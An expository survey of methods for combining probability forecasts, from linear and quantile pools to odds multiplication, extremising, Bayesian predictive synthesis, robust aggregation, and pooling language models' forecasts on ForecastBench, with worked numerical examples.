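It rains on 90% of the days when the pool's forecast is 70%. The forecasters' disagreement is 0.04 on the half of days when the signals conflict and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.02. If the pool's probabilities were calibrated, its Brier score would average −0.23. It actually averages −0.19, and the difference of 0.04 is twice the average disagreement. The pool still scores better than each forecaster, who averages −0.21.

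*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion without using a score. It uses F(y), the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If a forecast is calibrated, F(y) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. If a forecast is too wide, outcomes land near its middle too often, so F(y) stays closer to one half and its variance is smaller. For a linear pool, F(y) is the weighted average of the members' values. An average of quantities that have the same variance and are not perfectly correlated has a smaller variance than each of them, so a linear pool of different calibrated forecasts is always too wide.

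The extra spread from linear pooling can be an advantage when the members are too narrow, as real forecasts often are, because it corrects some of their overconfidence. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps to explain why the linear pool has done so well in practice. In Krüger's inflation study, tests found no evidence that any pool was miscalibrated. In his exchange-rate study, the pools for the Canadian dollar and the pound were significantly underconfident, however he chose the weights.

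### Averaging quantiles instead of probabilities

A linear pool averages the probabilities that the members give to each value. Quantile averaging averages the values that the members give at each probability level. Suppose two forecasters announce bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2. The first thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of being at or below 1.28, and the second thinks it has a 90% chance of being at or below 3.28, so the combined value at the 90% level is 2.28. Doing this at every probability level produces a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1.

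The linear pool of the same forecasts is also centred on 1, but its variance is 2, half from the members' own variance and half from the distance between their centres. Its 90% quantile is 2.85. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles always give the same mean, and that averaging quantiles gives the lower variance.

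Quantile averaging reduces the underconfidence but doesn't remove it. Under the CRPS, the quantile average's implied score is the weighted average of its members' implied scores, so disagreement no longer lowers it. Its actual score is still higher than the members' average, apart from odd cases, so with realistic members it remains underconfident. Krüger proves that a quantile average of fully calibrated forecasts isn't fully calibrated either. In his simulation with equally good members, the quantile average and the linear pool have the same mean forecast, with an expected squared error of 2.83. A calibrated forecast with that mean would also have an average variance of 2.83, but the quantile average's is 3.5 and the linear pool's is 4.17. On the CRPS, the quantile average scored only 0.01 to 0.02 better than the equal-weight linear pool.

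The evidence from real forecasts is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that quantile averaging did better on forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, also preferred it for wind-gust forecasts from neural networks that differed only in their random starting points. But *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examined 49 studies in which experts judged uncertain quantities. Quantile averages gave the most informative distributions, but a test at the 5% level would have rejected their statistical accuracy in 28 of the studies. If experts are already overconfident, averaging away their disagreement leaves the combination too narrow.

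Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that the choice should depend on why the members differ. They simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000 and combined four models that assumed different transmission rates. In one version, only two of the models assumed that immunity wanes. They drew 1,000 outcomes from each of ten possible truths and scored the combinations with the CRPS.

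Total cases over a year depend heavily on the assumption about immunity. There are 500 to 1,000 cases if immunity lasts or the disease dies out after the first wave, and 1,500 to 2,000 if immunity wanes and the disease persists. The linear pool kept a peak in each range, whereas the quantile average moved the upper peak to between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, a range to which no model assigned much probability. The linear pool scored better in 84% of the simulated outcomes.

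Waning immunity hardly affects the peak number of weekly cases, because the highest peak comes in the first wave, so here the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. Quantile averaging scored better in 54% of the outcomes, and in 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' rates, so that their differences were like sampling error. Howerton and colleagues drew the outcomes from the same kind of model as the forecasts. Real epidemics would be a harder test, because every model may be wrong in the same way.

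They also added a fifth model with an extreme transmission rate. Dropping the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities at each value before averaging improved the linear pool's forecast of peak cases in 69% of the outcomes. Trimming needs no past data, which is useful for projecting what would happen under a policy that may never be adopted.

### Recalibrating the pool

With past data, you can correct the pool's calibration directly. One method, the spread-adjusted pool, narrows or widens every member around its own median by a common factor before pooling. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that this can't help enough if all the members are centred far to the same side of the outcome. They recommend the beta-transformed pool:

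F(x) = B(w₁F₁(x) + … + w_K F_K(x))

Here B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which is defined between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. If both are 1, B changes nothing and the result is the linear pool. If both are larger than 1, B lowers low probabilities and raises high ones. In the example with two signals, α = β = 5 turns the pool's 30%, 50% and 70% into 9.9%, 50% and 90.1%, almost exactly the true chances.

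Gneiting and Ranjan prove that when the forecasts and the outcome are continuous and cover the same range, some α and β always give F(y) a variance of 1/12. This corrects the spread but doesn't guarantee full calibration. They tested the method on simulated outcomes that depended on one quantity known to all three forecasters, three quantities each known to only one forecaster, and noise. They fitted each combination to 500 cases by maximising the logarithmic score, then tested it on another 500.

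| Forecast | Variance of F(y) (ideal 0.083) | Typical standard deviation | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 0.085 | 1.73 | −1.992 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.94 | −1.922 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.081 | 1.62 | −1.892 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | 1.57 | −1.886 |

The linear pool was too wide, as the theory predicts, but scored better than any member. The other two pools were narrower than the members and scored better than the linear pool. The fitted α and β were about 1.5, and the fitted spread factor was 0.78. According to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), the beta-transformed pool is still less widely used than the linear pool.

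Allen and colleagues propose a more flexible correction for forecasts that consist of several runs of a model. They sort each model's runs from lowest to highest and give every rank its own weight. Extra weight on the middle ranks narrows the forecast, and extra weight on the lowest ranks shifts it down. The combination is still linear in the weights, so the quadratic programme for kernel scores can find the best weights.

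Allen and colleagues tested the method on hourly wind-speed forecasts for 82 Swiss weather stations, up to 33 hours ahead. The national weather service's three models supplied 11, 21 and 51 runs. They fitted the weights by minimising the CRPS on two years of data and tested them on a third. Weighting the ranks gave a CRPS penalty 10% to 18% smaller than the linear pool with fitted weights, and 20% to 30% smaller than the equal-weight pool.

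Much of this gain came from correcting the members. The raw forecasts overestimated the wind and were too narrow, and the fitted weights were largest on the lowest and highest runs, which shifted the forecasts down and widened them. When Allen and colleagues first corrected each model's bias and spread, combining the models helped much less, though weighting the ranks still gave the best CRPS. The larger weights now fell on the middle ranks, which narrowed the pool, offsetting the extra width that pooling calibrated forecasts adds.

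## How the sources' evidence determines the right combination

In the earlier example of two signals, both forecasters say 70% when both signals point to rain, and it rains on 90% of those days. A transformation fitted to past data can turn the 70% into 90%, but someone who knows how the forecasters got their numbers can work out the 90% without past data.

The best combination in that case is the probability of the outcome given all the reports. The outcome follows that distribution whenever the sources give those reports, so announcing it maximises the expected value of every strictly proper score. The choice of score affects only how much you lose on average by announcing something else. If the right probability is about 94% and you announce 80%, you lose an average of 0.020 on the Brier score and 0.081 nats on the logarithmic score.

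### Three ways two reports can arise

Tammet and colleagues start with an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". One source gives a claim a 30% chance of being true if the question means the city in England, and another gives it 80% if the question means the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the claim's chance of being true is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.8 = 55%. This is the linear pool again, and it is the right combination here because exactly one of the reports applies.

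Now suppose instead that both sources report on the same case from different evidence. One has looked at a picture and the other has read the accompanying text. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the prior odds o by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event happens than if it doesn't. The two sources therefore report odds of

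r₁ = o × L₁ and r₂ = o × L₂

If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the odds given both are

o × L₁ × L₂ = r₁r₂/o

With an even prior, o is 1 and you multiply the reported odds. Two reports of 80% give 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%.

With any prior other than 50%, you have to divide the product of the two forecasters' odds by the prior odds, because both reports already include the prior. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and two forecasters who have learnt nothing about tomorrow both say 30%. Multiplying their odds gives 15.5%, as if they had found evidence of dry weather. Dividing by the prior odds of 3 to 7 brings the answer back to 30%.

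The independence must hold among the wet days and, separately, among the dry days. In the two-signal example, the signals are independent over all days but not among the wet days alone. Both point to wet on 45% of wet days, whereas independence would make it 49%. Because this condition fails, multiplying the odds of two 70% forecasts gives 84% instead of the true 90%.

Averaging two sources' log-odds, which is the logarithmic pool with equal weights, is right when their evidence is independent, the prior is even, and each source reports twice the log-odds that its evidence justifies. Evidence worth 4 to 1 is then reported as 16 to 1, or 94%. The right combined log-odds are the sum of the justified ones, which is half the sum of the reported ones and therefore their average, so two reports of 94% should combine to 94%. Averaging is also right when both sources have seen the same evidence and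 report it correctly, since the second report adds nothing.

If two sources report 30% and 80%, averaging the probabilities gives 55%, averaging their log-odds gives 57%, and multiplying their odds with an even prior gives 63%. The two reports alone don't determine which answer is right.

### What the wrong rule costs

In simulations published in August 2026, Tammet and colleagues measured how much growth in wealth a gambler loses by using each rule where another one is exact. Each run had 100,000 rounds of the even-odds betting described earlier. The table gives the loss per round, in bits, from betting on the combined probability instead of the right one. One bit is a factor of two in wealth, or 0.69 nats.

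| How the reports arose | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds | Multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two readings applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, even prior | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

After 100 rounds of independent evidence, the gambler who averaged probabilities would typically have about 1/478 as much money as the one who multiplied odds. In a run with a 30% prior, multiplying odds without the correction lost 0.056 bits a round.

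Someone who can't tell which of these three situations applies can limit the loss to at most 0.070 by averaging log-odds. This result depends on the reports Tammet and colleagues simulated. With independent evidence, for instance, each source's signal was right between 55% and 95% of the time, and weaker signals would make the rules differ less.

All three rules lead to the same decision if you act whenever the combined probability is above one half. Multiplying odds gives more than 50% when p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which simplifies to p₁ + p₂ > 1. Averaging the probabilities or the log-odds gives more than 50% under the same condition. A test that counts only how often the more likely answer was correct therefore gives all three rules the same score.

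At other thresholds they differ. Tammet and colleagues considered a system that either sends an answer for human review, at a loss of c, or releases it, at a loss of 1 if it is faulty, so its threshold is c. They tried c = 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, and measured the excess loss over that of someone who knew in advance which answers were faulty. With independent evidence, multiplying odds had the lowest excess loss at every threshold, though the rules tied at 0.5. Averaging probabilities or log-odds did worse at 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.2, for example, the excess loss was 0.182 per answer against a minimum of 0.165. Where one of two readings applied, averaging had the lowest excess loss, and multiplying odds did worse at 0.2 and 0.8.

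Suppose a fault in an answer is initially as likely as not, two sources each report a 30% chance of one, and a review is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 20%. If the sources' evidence is independent, the right probability is 15.5%, and averaging the reports leads to an unnecessary review. If only one report applies, the right probability is 30%, and multiplying the odds leads to releasing an answer that should have been reviewed.

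### Extremising

Forecasters often average several probabilities and then push the result away from 50%, which they call extremising. A common method is to multiply the average log-odds by a factor above 1. For two sources, a factor of 2 gives the same result as multiplying their odds together. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies in which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

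Extremising makes up for evidence that the forecasters don't share. Suppose it rains when the sum of many small independent influences is positive. Each of two forecasters sees 30% of the influences, and both say 70%. If they saw entirely different influences, the chance of rain given both forecasts is 92%. If they shared half of the influences each saw, it is 77%. If they saw the same influences, it is 70%, so no extremising is needed.

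*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes forecasters by how much information each has and how much of it overlaps. It reports that extremising generally improves an average, but that teams of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) often need little or none. These teams' forecasts have already converged and are probably close to the best available. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise recommends little extremising for close collaborators and a lot for forecasts from very different sources.

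Extremising overcounts any evidence that both reports share, and no fixed factor can correct this. Suppose the prior odds of rain are even and two forecasters share one observation that is right 80% of the time. Each also has a private observation that is right 75% of the time. The shared observation multiplies the odds of rain by 4 if it points to rain and divides them by 4 if it points the other way. Each private observation does the same with a factor of 3. The table shows the cases in which the shared observation points to rain.

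| Private observations | Reports | Average log-odds | Multiplied odds | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wet | 92%, 92% | 92% | 99% | 97% |
| One wet, one dry | 92%, 57% | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| Both dry | 57%, 57% | 57% | 64% | 31% |

In the last row, both forecasters lean towards rain because of the same observation, but each has private evidence against rain. Together, their evidence points to dry weather, so any factor above zero leaves the forecast on the wrong side of 50%. Someone who knew this design could work out every observation from the reports and get all three rows right. Tammet and colleagues simulated a half-shared case with these accuracies, and the best fixed factor, 1.2, still lost 0.044 bits a round.

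One half is also the wrong starting point when the event is rare. If the prior is 10% and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 30%, each has found evidence for the event, and the right combined forecast is 62%. Pushing the average away from 50% with a factor of 2 gives 15.5%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) instead measures the adjustment from the decision maker's prior. Shared information then reduces how far the average should move from the prior, and can even mean moving it back towards the prior.

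### Forecasts as data

You rarely know exactly how the reports arose, but you may have beliefs about it. Bayesian predictive synthesis treats the forecasts as data and uses those beliefs to update your own forecast. If forecaster j announces the density h_j, the result is

p(y | forecasts) = ∫ α(y | x₁, …, x_J) h₁(x₁) × … × h_J(x_J) dx₁ … dx_J

The formula is easier to follow as a simulation in which you draw one value x_j from each forecaster's distribution and treat it as that forecaster's guess. The synthesis function α then gives your distribution for the outcome given these guesses. Averaging these distributions over many draws gives your forecast.

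If α picks one of the guesses at random, with fixed probabilities, the result is a linear pool. *Bayesian Spatial Predictive Synthesis* (2022) lists simple averaging and BMA among the special cases. α can also express other beliefs. Suppose two temperature forecasts are bell curves centred on 18°C and 22°C, each with a standard deviation of 2°C. If you believe that both run 1°C too warm, and that the average of the guesses, once corrected, misses by about 1.5°C, your forecast is a bell curve centred on 19°C with a standard deviation of about 2.1°C.

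You can estimate the parameters of α from past forecasts and outcomes, which lets the method learn about biases and about sources that tend to err together. But you have to choose the form of α, and that choice limits how good the result can be. According to *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula* (2024), the foundations date from the 1980s and 1990s, but nobody had proved the formula in its modern form. The paper gives two proofs. Economists have used the method to forecast GDP, inflation and oil prices. The formula above needs a forecast from every forecaster each time, and *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) deals with inflation surveys whose respondents vary from one round to the next.

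Tallman and West (2022), in *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis*, bring in the decisions that people will base on the forecasts. They start from a version of the method that looks like a linear pool:

f(y) ∝ π₀α₀(y)p₀(y) + π₁α₁(y)p₁(y) + … + π_Jα_J(y)p_J(y)

Here p_j is model j's forecast, π_j is its initial weight, and α_j(y) raises or lowers its contribution for particular outcomes. Suppose two equally weighted models give a 60% and a 20% chance of rain, and you halve the first model's contribution to rain because it raises too many false alarms. The combined chance of rain falls from 40% to 29%. The extra forecast p₀ is a deliberately wide fallback that gains weight when all the models forecast badly. With no fallback and every α_j equal to 1, the formula reduces to BMA.

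In the decision-based version, α_j(y) is the exponential of a multiple of the score that model j's recommended decision would earn if y happened. This form arises because Tallman and West set a target for the expected score, slightly above what the initial mixture implies, and, among the distributions that reach it, choose the one closest to the initial distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Focused Bayesian prediction also uses exponentials of scores, but the scores are for past data.

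For example, suppose carrying an umbrella scores −1 and getting wet scores −4. The best choice is to take the umbrella under the model that gives a 60% chance of rain, and to leave it under the model that gives 20%. The initial mixture implies an expected score of −0.90. Raising the target to −0.78 lowers the chance of rain from 40% to 37%, because following the second model on a wet day has the lowest score and so loses the most probability. This change reflects no new information about the weather, so a large increase in the target would be wishful thinking. Tallman and West suggest small increases, arguing that the initial mixture is itself only one choice and that a small change to it may lead to better decisions.

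### Combining without knowing the dependence

If you don't know how the sources' evidence is related, you can look for a rule that does tolerably well however it is related. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study two forecasters who each report the correct probability given their own evidence. The paper compares the combined forecast with that of someone who sees all the evidence and knows how it arose. The expected loss in Brier score, called the regret, equals the average squared difference between the combined forecast and this better-informed one. A good rule keeps the regret small in the worst case.

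The rule raises the product of the reported odds to a power α. Averaging log-odds corresponds to α = 0.5 and multiplying odds to α = 1. With α = 0.56, two reports of 80% combine to 82.5%, which is only slightly more extreme than the reports themselves.

The regret a rule can guarantee depends on how the evidence is assumed to relate to the outcome. If the forecasters' evidence bears directly on the outcome and is independent given that outcome, a rule of this form keeps the regret below 0.0226, and no rule can guarantee less than about 0.0225. Chen and colleagues also consider evidence about an underlying condition, such as the state of the atmosphere, that only makes rain more or less likely. The condition takes one of two forms, and the aggregator doesn't know the chance of rain under either. If the evidence is independent given the condition, their rule's worst regret is 0.0255, and no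 rule can guarantee less than 0.0234. A regret of 0.0255 corresponds to a typical error of 16 percentage points, so even the best rules can be far off in the worst case.

With no restriction on the dependence between sources, the lowest worst-case regret any rule can guarantee is 0.25, and always announcing 50% achieves it. Suppose two forecasters each see the toss of a different fair coin, and it rains if the coins match. Neither coin alone changes the chance of rain, so both forecasters always report 50%, but someone who saw both coins would know the weather for certain. The reports would be the same if it rained only when the coins differed, so no rule based on the reports can distinguish the two cases.

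Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, get further by looking at the pattern of reports over many days and assuming that each forecaster is calibrated. In their example, expert A forecasts a 1/3 chance of rain for the first two thirds of the period and 2/3 for the rest. Expert B forecasts 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 after that. Take 90 days:

| Days | Expert A | Expert B | Average | Implied chance of rain |
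|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 31–60 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 61–90 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Both experts are calibrated. B says 2/3 on the first 30 days, so it rains on 20 of them. A says 1/3 on the first 60 days, so it rains on 20 of those, all within the first 30. It therefore never rains on days 31 to 60, when both experts say 1/3. Someone who prepares for rain when its chance is above one half can make the right choice for every block of days by using both forecasts, but not by using either one alone.

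Calibrated forecasts are usually consistent with several chances of rain. Guo and colleagues choose the acts with the highest payoff guaranteed across all of them, and show that a linear programme can find these acts. If calibration is exact, the guaranteed payoff is at least as good as that of acting on the best single expert, but it can be lower than the payoff of someone who knows how the evidence arose. In the coin example, calibration adds only that it rains half the time, so the guarantee is no better than before. A decision maker can approach the guaranteed payoff over time without seeing outcomes, if the combinations of forecasts come from a fixed distribution. Someone who sees the outcomes can learn which act works best for each combination.

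Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, look for a combined forecast that is calibrated, so that people can use it for decisions not known in advance. They assume that the aggregator knows how common each kind of case is and each expert's forecast for it, for example from hospital records, but not the true chances. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of patient. One expert gives the first two kinds a 30% risk and the third 70%. The other gives the first kind 10% and the last two 60%. If both are calibrated, the second kind's risk must be 2 × 30% − 10% = 50%, and 2 × 60% − 70% gives the same figure. The combined forecasts are therefore 10%, 50% and 70%, with an expected Brier score of −0.183. The experts alone score −0.21 and −0.19, and their equal-weight average scores −0.188.

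Finding such combinations is harder in general. Tang and Zhang give an efficient method that works if the combined forecaster may randomise, so that two identical patients can get different forecasts. If identical patients must get the same forecast, even deciding whether any improvement exists is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. The problem is NP-hard even with only two experts, one of whom always states the overall average.

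### Pools of language models

With enough past outcomes, you can fit the combination without a theory of the evidence. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* tests this on language models' forecasts of real events from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. The study covers 70 models in 16 overlapping groups, and all the models in a group had answered the same set of 1,006 to 2,969 yes/no questions. It tests 1,121 pairs of models to see whether the two together could match or beat a stronger model, the one in their group that did best on the test questions.

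For each pair, the study chose the two weights that maximised the Brier score on half of the questions, then tested them on the other half. The learned linear rule is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, capped at 1, and the learned log-odds rule is a weighted sum of the two log-odds. The weights can't be negative but needn't sum to 1.

| Rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the best model | Pairs that did so | Pairs that matched or beat both their members |
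|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Average probability | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Average log-odds | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Product of odds to the power 0.56 | 9 of 16 | 3.9% | 54.0% |

The column for pairs better shows what a user could expect, since nobody can know in advance which pair will have the best test score. The study also split the questions at random, apparently without keeping related parts of the same question together, which may help the learned rules.

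Much of the linear rule's advantage may come from lowering forecasts that are too high. In a group of nine models, the best single model scored −0.180, the best log-odds pair −0.173, and the best linear pair −0.152. The linear pair's weights were 0.45 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.23 on Mistral Large, which sum to 0.68, so an event that both models put at 90% gets 61%. To check whether recalibration explained the gains, the study adjusted each weaker model separately with a slope and an intercept on its log-odds. The best adjusted model matched the benchmark in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. This suggests that combining helps beyond recalibration, although the study didn't test multiplying a single model's probability by a constant, as the linear rule does.

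Allowing more than two models helped little. The linear rule succeeded in 11 groups with two models allowed, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

When both models give the same forecast, the combination multiplies its log-odds by the sum of the fitted weights, so a sum above 1 makes the forecast more extreme. If the models' evidence were independent and correctly stated, and the prior were even, the sum would be 2. In the best log-odds pair from each of the sixteen groups, the sum ranged from 0.76 to 1.58 and was above 1 in nine. Models that learned from much the same text would produce sums well below 2, as would overconfident models, and the weights can't distinguish the two.
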